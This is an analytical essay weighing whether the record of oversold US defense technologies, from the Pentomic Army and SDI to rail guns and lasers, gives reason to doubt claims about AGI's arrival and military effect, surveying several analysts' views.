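# Past defense technology hype as an argument against claims about artificial general intelligence

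## The argument from past defense hype and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Leaders of some AI companies say that it is close, and some American officials and defense writers expect it, or AI more generally, to transform warfare. Other national security analysts argue for discounting claims about AGI. They say that defense establishments have announced technological transformations many times before, that most of those announcements promised too much, and that people now announce AGI in the same terms.

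Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, states the historical half of the argument plainly. Plummer, a former senior official at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), describes a "graveyard" of American defense revolutions. It includes the Pentomic Army, a 1950s reorganization for nuclear battlefields; the "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), the 1990s thesis that sensors, computers and precision weapons were changing the nature of warfare; and Future Combat Systems, an Army plan of the early 2000s for networked brigades of vehicles, drones and sensors. Inkstick's *The NYT Op-Ed Page Just Published an AI Weapons Infomercial* more bluntly describes "miracle weapons" that cost too much and achieved too little. But Plummer is writing about the AI that the Pentagon can buy now, and grants that it may yet revolutionize war, so using this record against claims about AGI requires a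 further step.

Past claims about defense technology do sound like current claims about AI. In 1970 General William Westmoreland, then Army Chief of Staff, believed that the sensors and electronics on trial in Vietnam might prove as revolutionary as the helicopter or the tank, according to a newspaper report that appears in the Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare*. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, collects many more examples. Sheila Widnall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, thought an airborne laser might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip; the Pentagon mothballed it in 2011. Today Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promises in his AI strategy that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade", and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt compares its effect on war to that of nuclear weapons,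 as Steckler (2026) reports.

Similar wording proves less than it seems to, because officials would presumably talk this way about a real revolution too. In terms of odds:

odds of a transformation after the announcement = odds before it × (chance of such an announcement if the transformation is real ÷ chance of it if it is not)

If officials describe nearly every large program as revolutionary, the fraction in brackets is close to 1 and a listener learns almost nothing from the announcement. The argument therefore depends on how often such programs delivered what officials promised.

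### Reasoning from a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. If the new case belongs to the class and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will turn out a certain way equals the share of past cases that did. That share is the base rate. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the method to help planners who study only the details of their own project and so underestimate its cost and duration. Lin counts this habit, the planning fallacy, among the causes of excessive optimism in weapons buying.

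An argument from past cases is strong when those cases resemble the new one in whatever caused their outcomes, when nobody chose them because of their outcomes, and when observers agree on what the outcomes were. The defense record has problems with all three conditions.

The argument assumes that claims about AGI resemble past defense hype. In his 1996 critique of the RMA, the strategist Colin Gray warned against dubious historical analogy (Wirtz 2025, *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*). His warning applies to skeptics as much as to enthusiasts. For the analogy to hold, the overselling must have the same cause in both cases. Lin attributes overselling in defense to program managers who must protect their budgets, rivalry between the armed services, and a "can-do" military culture that treats doubt as defeatism. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*,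 argues that comparable incentives operate on AGI, since AI firms, defense contractors and acquisition offices all gain from talk of a race to superintelligence. If Lindsay is right, much of the defense precedent applies to AGI.

Yet Lin leaves AI off his list of oversold weapons and discusses it separately as a different kind of technology. Rail guns and lasers are artifacts, limited by physics and factory production. In the account that defense-technology entrepreneurs favor, AI is "architectural" because it reorganizes things that already exist, as the assembly line and the shipping container did, and engineers can revise software without manufacturing new hardware. Lin doubts that the contrast fully holds in practice, since economics and organizations also constrain large software systems. His own example of Future Combat Systems gives another reason to doubt it. He classes the program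 with the artifacts, but its promise was largely architectural, since the Army conceived it as a "system of systems" whose value lay in coordination. The Army spent at least $19 billion on it before it was cancelled.

The sample is also biased. A list of failures cannot show what share of promised defense revolutions failed. Lin chose his main cases (missile defense, rail guns, hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons such as lasers) because people had made revolutionary claims for them and because most still matter today, which tilts the list toward unfinished technologies. Successful technologies become routine, and people stop seeing them as revolutions. Lin also notes a bias in the other direction, since people hear little about innovations that experience showed to be worthless. Only a count of both the correct and incorrect forecasts, all recorded in advance, could establish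 the proportion that failed.

Even the outcomes are disputed, so the same war can be cited as a success or as a source of hype. Lin argues that the 1991 Gulf War showed that American investment in precision weapons, stealth and sensors during the 1970s and 1980s had worked. The Quincy Institute attributes the victory more to the volume of bombs and the weakness of the Iraqi army.

The argument also depends on which reference class is used. AGI belongs with Pentagon technology programs, but also with earlier forecasts about AI and with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which spread through many uses and need complementary changes before they pay off. Statistics has no rule for choosing the right class, and the choice can affect a forecast more than anything else does. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, applied several classes to a different question, the chance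 that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. The answers ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a more than 1,600-fold spread that came only from the choice and handling of the classes. Military forecasts are probably sensitive to this choice too.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

The phrase "AGI claims" covers two different predictions. The arrival claim is that AGI will exist soon. The military effect claim is that AGI, or AI in general, will transform warfare or give its owner a decisive advantage. Writers often make both claims together. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Ben Zweibelson expects AGI within a decade or sooner and calls it "the ultimate asymmetric weapon", beyond even the precedent set by nuclear weapons.

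The history of the MIRV, a system that lets one missile strike several widely separated targets, is good evidence against promises of lasting military advantage but no evidence against predictions that a technology will arrive. The United States deployed it in the early 1970s, and it worked. American policymakers assumed that the Soviet Union would need a generation to match it, and in 1971 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird called it the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. The Soviets soon built their own and put them on heavier missiles that could carry more warheads. Lin uses the case to illustrate the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that one new weapon will end a competition in which the adversary can still respond.

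The chance that AGI arrives by a given date and gives its owner a decisive advantage equals the chance that it arrives by then multiplied by the chance that it is decisive if it does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone puts each at 50 percent, which makes the combined chance 25 percent. If they lower the second figure to 10 percent because of the MIRV example, the combined chance falls to 5 percent, but their estimate of arrival is still 50 percent. A skeptic therefore can't conclude from failed military transformations that AGI is far off, nor can an enthusiast conclude from rapid improvement in AI that the first country to build AGI will dominate.

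Lindsay observes that "AGI" can mean anything from human-level performance, or competence in economically useful work, to a transhuman superintelligence. A modest definition makes claims about AGI's arrival easier to support and claims about its military effects harder to support. A forecaster who switches between definitions can make both look well supported.

### How announced revolutions fall short

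Some devices never worked well enough to use. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force instead of explosive propellant, and canceled it in 2021. Heat wore out the barrels, the gun fired slowly, and ships could not supply enough electrical power. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which followed President Reagan's speech of March 1983, aimed to shield the United States from Soviet ballistic missiles. It cost tens of billions of dollars and, according to Lin, never led to the deployment of a defensive weapon.

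Other technologies worked but still did not change the course of a war. Germany's V-2 missile and Me 262 jet fighter far outperformed ordinary weapons in the Second World War, but they came late and took resources from proven weapons. The tactical nuclear weapons behind the Pentomic Army also existed, but according to Plummer they proved politically unusable, and the Army found that it had built units too small for sustained combat.

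In other cases the change came, but later than its advocates had predicted and in a form they had not described. Wirtz regards the drones of the Russia-Ukraine war as the next phase of the information-based revolution that strategists proclaimed thirty years ago. To his knowledge, nobody in the debates of the 1990s foresaw anything like them. GPS, on which nearly every American military platform now depends, also matured slowly, although officials had hardly oversold it. Government auditors complained in 1977 that its future users had not formally established a need for it, and soldiers' receivers still weighed eight kilograms at the start of the 1991 Gulf War.

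These outcomes support different conclusions. Devices that never worked are a reason to doubt that a promised technology will arrive, while those that worked without much consequence are a reason to doubt its military effect. Delayed success is a reason to doubt only the predicted date, and a defense ministry that took it as proof of failure would be making the opposite mistake.

Which technologies count as failures also changes with time. In 1969 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of the simple neural networks of the day, and many took it to mean that such networks would never be useful for real tasks. Funding and interest fell in the 1970s. Neural networks then went through several more rounds of enthusiasm before their breakthrough in the 2010s (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025, *Semantic Web And Software Agents*). An analyst listing failed technologies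 in 1975 could reasonably have included neural networks. Hypersonic missiles, which Russia has fired at Ukraine without decisive effect, may count as a disappointment today and be classified differently in twenty years.

### Amara's law and the hype cycle

The futurist Roy Amara summarized this pattern by saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Lin's explanation is that early forecasts concentrate on direct uses, many of which disappoint because the supporting technology and infrastructure do not exist yet. Over time, engineers solve the practical problems, and indirect uses appear that nobody anticipated. In an example he borrows from Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy secretary of defense, the obvious military use of electricity would have been to electrocute enemy soldiers, but its real value came through radio, radar, satellites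 and guided weapons.

Amara's law only partly helps a skeptic, because it supports doubt about a forecast for next year but weakens doubt about a forecast for a generation from now. It does not specify where the short run ends. For a weapons program, Lin suggests measuring from the first commitment of resources to full operational capability. AGI has no comparable delivery point, and its definition is still in dispute. The law also best fits technologies that survived, which so far do not include the rail gun.

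The hype cycle, which the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995, describes the same pattern in more detail. It combines a bell-shaped curve of excitement, which rises and collapses, with an S-shaped curve of technical maturity, which climbs slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The combined curve has five stages: a new idea triggers interest, expectations reach an inflated peak, failures bring a "trough of disillusionment", users gradually learn what the technology is good for, and the technology settles into routine productive use.

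This model describes some technologies but is not a law. Its last two stages require the maturity curve to rise, so a device that never works goes through only the peak and the trough. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) reports in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that researchers have called the model a folk theory and criticized it as inaccurate and simplistic. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe AI as a changing collection of techniques, each with its own cycle. Their example is the software agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf. In 1996 an expert warned that companies that ignored agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later the same expert conceded that the assumptions had been too high, but by December 2024 the head of Microsoft was predicting that agents would absorb the logic of business software. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen add that earlier inflated expectations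 prove nothing about the future.

Belsunces Gonçalves raises a different problem with AGI, which is that its promoters set their promises so far into an undefined future that nobody can check them now. This complaint is fair when applied to talk of civilizational transformation, but less fair when applied to forecasts that name a capability and a year, since anyone can see if those turn out to be wrong.

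Sponsors can be as wrong to abandon a technology out of disillusionment as to fund it because of hype. *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence* reports that after earlier AI hype collapsed, funders including the US military backed away from the field and abandoned promising lines of research.

### The precedents in order

The American cases overlap, and several are successive names for related ambitions. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* traces the Pentagon's "transformation" of the 2000s back to Soviet theory in the 1980s, and argues that Washington failed to deliver changes that are still necessary.

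- **1950s:** The US Army reorganizes into Pentomic battle groups for nuclear war, then abandons the design.
- **Late 1950s to 1975:** The Army develops nuclear-armed missile interceptors; their one operational site closes within months of opening.
- **1960s and 1970s:** The first AI boom gives way to the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest.
- **1970:** Westmoreland predicts a revolution from the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam.
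- **1980s:** Expert systems, programs that reason from encoded human knowledge, drive a second AI boom, and another winter follows.
- **1983 to 1993:** The United States pursues SDI, then shifts its emphasis to defenses against shorter-range missiles.
- **1991 and 1992:** The Gulf War ends in a rapid coalition victory, and Pentagon officials warn of a coming "military-technical revolution".
- **1990s:** The RMA thesis spreads, along with network-centric warfare, the doctrine that linking sensors, commanders and weapons in one network multiplies combat power.
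- **Early 2000s:** Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld promotes "transformation", and the Army begins Future Combat Systems.
- **2014:** The Pentagon announces the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to regain a military lead through AI, autonomy and human-machine teams.
- **2017:** The Pentagon launches Project Maven to analyze drone and satellite imagery with machine learning.
- **2023:** Hicks announces Replicator, a drive to field large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons within 18 to 24 months.
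- **January 2026:** The Pentagon releases its AI Acceleration Strategy, which, as War on the Rocks reports, requires adoption of the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release.

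## Three views of what the record shows about AGI

National security writers draw three conclusions from this history. Some take it as a reason to doubt current promises about AI. Others think that it is a poor guide to AGI, or that the stakes are high enough that governments should plan for AGI regardless of what happened to earlier programs. A third group expects AI to change economies and armies a great deal, but over decades.

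### The case for doubt

Lindsay, a scholar of military information technology at Georgia Tech, takes the most skeptical view. He puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero" and admits that this opinion is unpopular. He defines AGI strictly, as one system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in every area. He accepts that machines will beat people at many particular tasks, as they already do at chess and go.

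Half of his case is about motive. He points to the firms and contractors that gain from talk of a race, and to the debate over cyberwar, in which people exaggerated the threat of catastrophic attack and neglected everyday espionage. The cyberwar debate is the closest he comes to citing a defense precedent, since he mentions neither SDI nor the RMA.

The other half concerns judgment. Military theorists describe decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors already do much of the observing, automated weapons can act, and AI can fill in missing data with statistical predictions. Lindsay argues that judgment, by which he means the goals, values and meanings that guide the whole loop, is as human a function as it was in the Bronze Age. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that "computers don't give a damn", and thinks large language models still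 cannot make moral or institutional commitments.

These arguments don't justify an estimate as low as his. If incentives make announcements of AGI uninformative, the announcements give a listener no reason to change an earlier estimate, which need not be near zero. The argument from judgment could justify a lower estimate, but only if AGI has to care about outcomes. A system might write software, plan logistics and analyze intelligence better than any person without caring about any of it, and it would still count as AGI under a definition based on performance. Lindsay's point is a stronger objection to the claim about military effect, because somebody still has to decide what a war is for.

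Lindsay also accuses AGI's prophets of contradicting themselves. His main example is Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt, Craig Mundie and Eleanor Runde, which predicts that AI will become a key determinant of world order and also that it will destabilize the world. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, and Lindsay thinks this explains why stories about AGI can be used to justify any policy. The charge is only partly fair. One of the passages he quotes says that AI will be destabilizing if nobody manages it, which doesn't contradict a forecast that assumes somebody will.

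The historical case comes mostly from other writers, who apply it to weapons. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, directed its 2024 brief at Replicator. It recounts that in Vietnam the enemy countered the "electronic battlefield" with simple measures such as decoys and fake bridges. Government auditors who studied the 1991 air war against Iraq calculated that the coalition used an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target it destroyed, although the Pentagon and its contractors had claimed that one laser-guided bomb would be enough. In Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents used improvised explosives to devastating effect against a far better equipped force. The institute concludes that adversaries find cheap answers to expensive systems, and that technology can't replace strategy.

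The brief also compares the F-35 fighter, which took 23 years to get from conception to approval for full-rate production, with Replicator, whose backers wanted large numbers of new systems within 18 months. It therefore puts the burden of proof on the advocates in the Pentagon and industry.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The United States failed in Vietnam and Afghanistan for political reasons too, so those defeats don't show that the sensors or drones performed badly. The brief also played down the drones in Ukraine as adaptations of existing technology, but a year later Wirtz saw a revolution in progress in the same war.

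Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026), in *The Pentagon Is Going "AI First"*, use the same examples to argue against Defense Secretary Hegseth's plans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" institution and set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to put AI into combat, intelligence and office work within months. Abou-Elias and Hartung call the belief that technological progress equals security a "timeworn myth". They object just as much to the haste, because they say the plan treats procedural safeguards as obstacles and Hegseth's memorandum gives no real guidance on obeying the laws of war. Both work at the Quincy Institute. Their article doesn't mention AGI, and it adds no independent evidence about the past because it closely repeats the institute's examples.

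### Why officials oversell weapons

Lin, a Stanford researcher trained as a physicist, gives the most careful version of the historical argument. He tries to explain why intelligent officials keep promising too much, and the cases he studies fail at different points.

The rail gun failed as a device. Its supporters promised it would hit targets more than 200 nautical miles away. An officer of the Navy's research arm called it a "revolutionary leap", and an executive at the contractor BAE Systems expected it to revolutionize naval warfare. Test shots did reach hypersonic speed, more than five times the speed of sound, but the Navy never overcame the gun's problems with wear and power. It canceled the gun and turned to hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons, which Lin also considers oversold.

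For the airborne laser, the Pentagon mounted a megawatt-class chemical laser on a modified Boeing 747, intending to destroy ballistic missiles just after launch. The weakness this time was that the concept required a fleet of these aircraft "circling slowly inside enemy air space", as Robert Gates, then defense secretary, explained. Even a perfect laser would not have solved that problem. Officials and contractors have promised for nearly twenty years that directed-energy weapons would be transformative, yet when Lin wrote, the United States had not put one into full operational service.

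Hypersonic missiles exist and armies use them. The US Army calls its own version "game-changing", and the strategist Andrew Krepinevich suggested that accurate hypersonic weapons might severely disrupt the strategic balance. But Ukrainian defenders intercepted many of Russia's hypersonic missiles, and those that got through did not do much more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles. Of these weapons, only the rail gun resembles a predicted technology that failed to arrive, although it did work on the test range.

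Lin attributes overoptimism to psychological, cultural and organizational causes. One psychological cause is that busy officials may judge a weapon by a single striking attribute, such as its speed, and give little weight to cost or maintenance. An animated video of a weapon is easier to absorb than a paper that lists its drawbacks. People also demand less proof of welcome news than of unwelcome news. A briefing on missile defense may therefore focus on successful test intercepts and omit the decoys that nobody has tested against.

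The cultural causes start with the Second World War. Many Americans remember radar and the atomic bomb as the technologies that won it, though scholars still debate how much each contributed. The military's "can-do" attitude adds to this faith in technology. General James Abrahamson, the director of SDI, said that "we can do just about anything, technically, if we just decide to do it".

The organizational pressure extends beyond program managers and rival services to politicians, who like programs that bring jobs to their districts. Lin uses the term "strategic misrepresentation" for deliberately distorting forecasts to win approval or money, but notes that outsiders cannot tell it apart from sincere enthusiasm. Drawing on the political scientist Kendrick Kuo, he adds that the temptation is greatest when a country's commitments exceed its resources, because a new technology then seems like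 a cheap way to close the gap.

Several of these causes could operate as easily in an AI company as in the Pentagon. In one of Lin's examples of confirmation bias, an advocate of AI targeting cites benchmark scores as proof of reliability and dismisses failures as anomalies. Rivalry between the Army, Navy and Air Force has no exact counterpart among AI firms, although competition for investors may have a similar effect.

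The "fallacy of the last move", the assumption that a rival will not respond to a new weapon, is harder to apply to AGI. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, introduced the idea in 1969. The Soviet Union could respond to the MIRV, but people who expect AGI to be decisive claim that a rival would have no chance to respond, because the first AGI could improve itself and shut competitors out. A skeptic who calls this claim a fallacy still has to show what a rival could do.

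In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival in a first strike or defend itself perfectly against nuclear attack. Both tasks are enormously complex, and nobody can test a solution under real conditions. The rival could also use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks, move weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. Fearon concludes that even a country with a huge lead in economic and conventional military power could not safely invade a nuclear peer. He still worries that AGI could help small groups build biological, chemical or radiological weapons and run campaigns of mass subversion.

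### Why Lin judges AI separately

Lin leaves AI off his list because its advocates present it as an architectural technology, but this does not lead him to accept their promises. He compares particular systems instead, because he considers AI too broad to succeed or fail as a whole.

Some of the military's AI works well. It has made infrared satellites more sensitive to missile launches. A radar-warning receiver on a fighter aircraft identifies threats faster and more accurately than older equipment. The Air Force uses a program called PANDA to monitor thousands of components on more than 3,000 aircraft and predict which will fail. Another program searches the Pentagon's thousands of policy documents.

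Other systems failed in ways that a person would not. Developers trained one experimental algorithm to recognize missiles using images of a single missile seen at a slant. When testers showed it several missiles from nearly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time, and it assigned 90 percent confidence to its wrong answers. Developers trained another system on normal human movement, and a squad of marines got past it by hiding under cardboard boxes and somersaulting for more than 1,000 feet.

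These failures are good evidence against trusting a recognition system outside the conditions it was trained for. They are much weaker evidence about AGI, because both systems did one narrow task and the missile detector was trained on almost nothing. The successes do not show that AI transforms war either, since most of them make existing work faster or cheaper.

Lin also recommends a middle course. He thinks a technology needs some optimism to get started and that critics should not condemn it for its first setbacks. But he wants independent reviews and spending that rises only as a program demonstrates progress. A government could apply that rule to AI without first deciding whether AGI is near.

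### Planning for AGI whatever the record shows

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, start from a different kind of failure. They argue that before three past crises, policymakers could see many of the underlying forces but had not planned for the hardest version of what followed. The September 11 attacks ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab revolts pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and the invasion of Ukraine upset the Biden administration's hopes for a stable relationship with Russia. Chorev and Predd advise leaders to prepare for AI's disruptions whether those leaders are "bullish or bearish" about the technology.

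This argument doesn't need AGI to be likely. Preparation is worth its cost when

chance of AGI × loss that preparation would prevent > cost of preparing

Suppose planning costs $1 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion loss if AGI came. Planning would then be worth its cost if the chance of AGI were above 0.1 percent, so someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely could still support planning.

The same calculation, however, can justify almost anything. The backers of a missile shield or a new bomber can also name a catastrophe large enough to outweigh long odds. The defense record mostly documents overestimates of military effect, which in this calculation would become overestimates of the loss. The argument therefore supports cheap contingency plans much better than it supports a crash program, whose higher cost makes the chance of AGI matter again.

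Mark Beall's *DoD & AGI Preparedness* rejects the defense precedents more directly. Beall, a former Pentagon official for AI policy, distinguishes the competition with China, which he considers familiar great-power politics, from a race toward superintelligence that he calls "alien to our strategic thinking". If he is right, no weapons program belongs in the same reference class. As evidence he offers the fears of the people building the systems, some of whom are buying remote bunkers, and he says that "only a fool" would dismiss their warning with certainty. That claim is weak enough for Lindsay to accept, since he describes the chance as not precisely zero. Beall also relies on the people whose testimony Lindsay distrusts most, although buying a bunker is better evidence of fear than giving a speech, because it costs more.

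Skeptics have also misjudged AI. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson recalls that until recently strategists and policy experts could laugh at AI futurists. Early language models made gross errors of logic, AI-generated video was laughably bad, and few people even in Silicon Valley took the security threat of AGI seriously. This is a fair reply to anyone who cites only the failures of enthusiasts. But Zweibelson also chose his examples knowing how they turned out, and rapid improvement in language and video does not show that AGI will follow within a decade.

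Another reason to plan applies even if AGI never comes. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that feared a rival was about to gain a disarming first strike might attack first, even if the capability was a fantasy. By this reasoning, hype is itself a security problem, and a government that doesn't believe it still has to consider rivals that do. Marcus describes a similar effect in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, arguing that people who proclaimed AGI to be imminent hoped to slow its development but accelerated it instead.

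### Real technology, slow change

Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, divides the debate over AGI, which he defines as human-level intelligence, into three camps. Sprinters, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, believe AGI is imminent and will give its first owner a lasting advantage. Skeptics think it is decades away, if it comes at all. Marathoners expect large but uneven improvements, sector by sector, but no AGI by 2030 and perhaps none ever. Webster considers marathoners the dominant camp among experts in both the United States and China.

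The camps would spend money differently. Sprinters would put AI ahead of every other long-term defense investment, which could mean giving up a new fighter or attack submarine. Skeptics would buy more ships and long-range weapons. Marathoners would focus on deploying existing models.

Webster recommends the marathon mainly as a hedge, since Washington could scale its efforts up or down as the evidence changes. He faults the skeptics for having little protection if they are wrong. The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in about two years, and he warns that governments may notice such changes late. But noticing late would also hurt the marathon strategy, because a government that plans to speed up when AGI looks close has to recognize in time that it is close.

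*The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) makes the fullest argument for this view. Horowitz and Kahn consider AI a very powerful invention but think superintelligence is unlikely to be imminent. Their precedents are two civilian technologies, electricity and the combustion engine, whose gains were not all captured by any one inventor or country. Benjamin Franklin showed that lightning was electricity in 1752, Alessandro Volta built a battery in 1799, and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, yet most homes waited years more for power outlets. Nicolaus Otto built his combustion engine in Germany in 1876, but the American company Ford became the most prominent early leader in cars through better production methods.

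Horowitz and Kahn use these cases against two claims, that AGI will come soon and that whoever builds it first will lock everyone else out. The engine example works well against the second claim. The electricity example is less convincing against the first, because the length of the delay depends on when you start counting. Researchers have worked on neural networks since the middle of the twentieth century, so a reader could conclude that AI has already gone through much of its slow period.

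Their evidence from 2025 was also mixed. They judged GPT-5 an ordinary advance within weeks of its release, a short time for judging a trend. They cite industry estimates that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88 percent of pilot projects never reach production. Those figures, if accurate, show how badly organizations adopt AI but are weak evidence of how capable it will become. They mainly recommend that Washington train officials, modernize its data systems and put AI to use faster, and the figures fit that recommendation. They argue that China already emphasizes adoption and wants AI to become part of its national infrastructure by 2030.

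In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by rejecting a precedent that enthusiasts favor, the first atomic bomb. Everyone could see that the bomb had worked, and its effects on the world were immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no clear threshold between AGI and what came before, and they think people and institutions would need time to make use of it. Webster lists both men among his skeptics, but their argument about slow diffusion is the one the marathoners make.

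Other security specialists object to treating AGI as a finish line. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) calls the term arbitrary and praises the White House for leaving it out of its AI Action Plan. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races between the United States and China. A country could reach the frontier first and still lose others, such as the races to bring AI into national security organizations and the wider economy.

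Planners and marathoners are closer than their titles suggest. Horowitz and Predd helped edit the same volume on the AGI race, and Horowitz and Kahn say officials should not stop thinking about AGI. The two camps disagree more about what to give up for it.

### Who uses which precedent

Few writers explicitly compare AGI with SDI or the RMA. Fearon comes close, because SDI also originally promised a perfect defense against nuclear missiles, but the editors' summary of his argument doesn't mention SDI. People who write about failed defense programs are usually arguing about weapons that the Pentagon wants to buy. People who write about AGI instead draw comparisons with nuclear weapons, electricity or political panics. One Lawfare essay expresses doubt about predictions of AGI by 2027 and compares the present mood to the red scares and to the domino theory that helped lead the United States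 into Vietnam.

| Writer | Precedent | Claim or policy at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Quincy Institute | Electronic battlefield, RMA, drone warfare | Military effect of Replicator and other AI weapons |
| Abou-Elias and Hartung | Vietnam, the Gulf War, Iraq and Afghanistan | Military effect of the "AI-first" plan |
| Lin | Missile defense, rail guns, lasers, hypersonic missiles | Short-term military effect of new weapons |
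| Lindsay | Exaggerated fears of cyberwar | Arrival and military effect of AGI |
| Chorev and Predd | September 11, the Arab revolts, Ukraine | Waiting for certainty before planning |
| Webster, describing skeptics | Dot-com bubble | Arrival of AGI soon, and heavy investment in it |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Electricity, combustion engine | Arrival of AGI soon, and a permanent lead for its inventor |
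| Narayanan and Kapoor | Nuclear weapons, as a contrast | AGI as a visible turning point |
| Lawfare | Red scares, domino theory | AGI by 2027 |

The programs that make the defense argument persuasive appear almost entirely in disputes over military effect. Anyone who cites the rail gun against a forecast of AGI by 2030 is making an inference that Lin does not make. The dot-com bubble is also an awkward precedent for those who doubt claims about AGI, because investors lost fortunes on a technology that later changed the economy.

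### Four questions that divide the views

1. How often do forecasts of military transformation fail? Lin and the Quincy Institute describe enough failures to justify suspicion, but neither gives a rate. Doubters need the rate to be high. Chorev and Predd could accept a high rate and still recommend planning.
2. Does anyone measure AI progress better than the Pentagon measured its earlier programs? Lindsay calls the data on AI progress contested and heavily interpreted. Webster, who is no sprinter, says that recent advances have consistently outrun experts' forecasts.
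3. Does commercial funding set AI apart from weapons programs with a single customer? The entrepreneurs whom Lin describes say that spending their own capital forces them to deliver working products. The Quincy Institute fears that investors will hurry untested weapons into service, and Lindsay suspects a bubble.
4. Does better AI become greater military power? Sprinters expect an early lead to reinforce itself. Horowitz and Kahn think the result depends on adoption, Lindsay thinks it depends on human judgment, and Fearon doubts that any lead in AI could cancel a rival's nuclear weapons.

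## The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1993

By 1983 US Army officials had been telling Congress for two decades that missile defense was practically ready. Lin gives two examples in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*. In 1961 the Army's research director, Richard Morse, testified that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of the Nike Zeus interceptor. Five years later Army Secretary Stanley Resor said engineers had solved all the major problems of its successor, Nike-X. Both systems were part of the nuclear-armed program that ended with the short-lived 1975 site that guarded missile silos in North Dakota.

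On March 23, 1983, President Reagan conceded in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan, 1983) that threatening retaliation had deterred nuclear war for more than three decades. But he called on the scientists who had created nuclear weapons to make those weapons "impotent and obsolete", as Time's *Reagan for the Defense* reported. Strictly speaking, he promised a research effort with a very large goal. He named no weapon and no price, and he warned that the work might not be finished by the end of the century.

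### A shield in layers

The main technical study came after the speech. In the summer of 1983 a panel of more than fifty scientists and engineers under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, looked for ways to meet Reagan's goal. They concluded that a defense with several layers might eventually work and recommended a large research program. The administration planned to spend about $26 billion on it over five years, and in 1984 the Pentagon set up the SDI Organization (SDIO) to run it.

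A long-range missile's flight has four phases, and the panel wanted to attack in each. In the boost phase, which lasted three to five minutes for the missiles of the time, the rocket burns and its hot exhaust is easy to see. In the post-boost phase, a small vehicle releases the warheads one by one, along with any decoys. In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for about twenty minutes. In the terminal phase, they fall back through the atmosphere.

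The attraction of layers is that their failures multiply:

share of warheads that get through = (share that layer 1 misses) × (share that layer 2 misses) × (share that layer 3 misses) × …

Suppose the Soviet Union launches 10,000 warheads against a missile defense with three layers. If each layer stops 90 percent of the warheads that reach it, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, get through, and ten land. If each layer stops 70 percent, 270 land. Even ten warheads could destroy ten cities, so a shield meant to replace deterrence needs very effective layers.

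The multiplication also assumes that the layers would have failed independently, but they would not have. They would have shared sensors and software, so a single error could have weakened all of them. A large Soviet missile could also carry ten warheads and many decoys, so each missile that survived the boost phase would have added dozens of objects for the later layers to sort out. This made the boost phase critical. A weapon had only minutes to reach a missile thousands of kilometers away, so planners turned to lasers and particle beams.

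### Edward Teller's X-ray laser

The most dramatic candidate came from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California, which the physicist Edward Teller had helped found. Designers there proposed surrounding a nuclear bomb with thin metal rods. When the bomb exploded, its radiation would make each rod emit a narrow beam of X-rays just before the rod vaporized. If each rod had been aimed at a different missile beforehand, one bomb could in principle destroy many missiles.

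Livermore tested the idea in underground nuclear explosions in Nevada. In December 1983 Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that the X-ray laser was entering its engineering phase, implying that the basic science was settled. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons program, disagreed and drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it. A year later Teller told the arms negotiator Paul Nitze and the national security adviser Robert McFarlane that one device the size of a desk might shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force if all the missiles came into its view.

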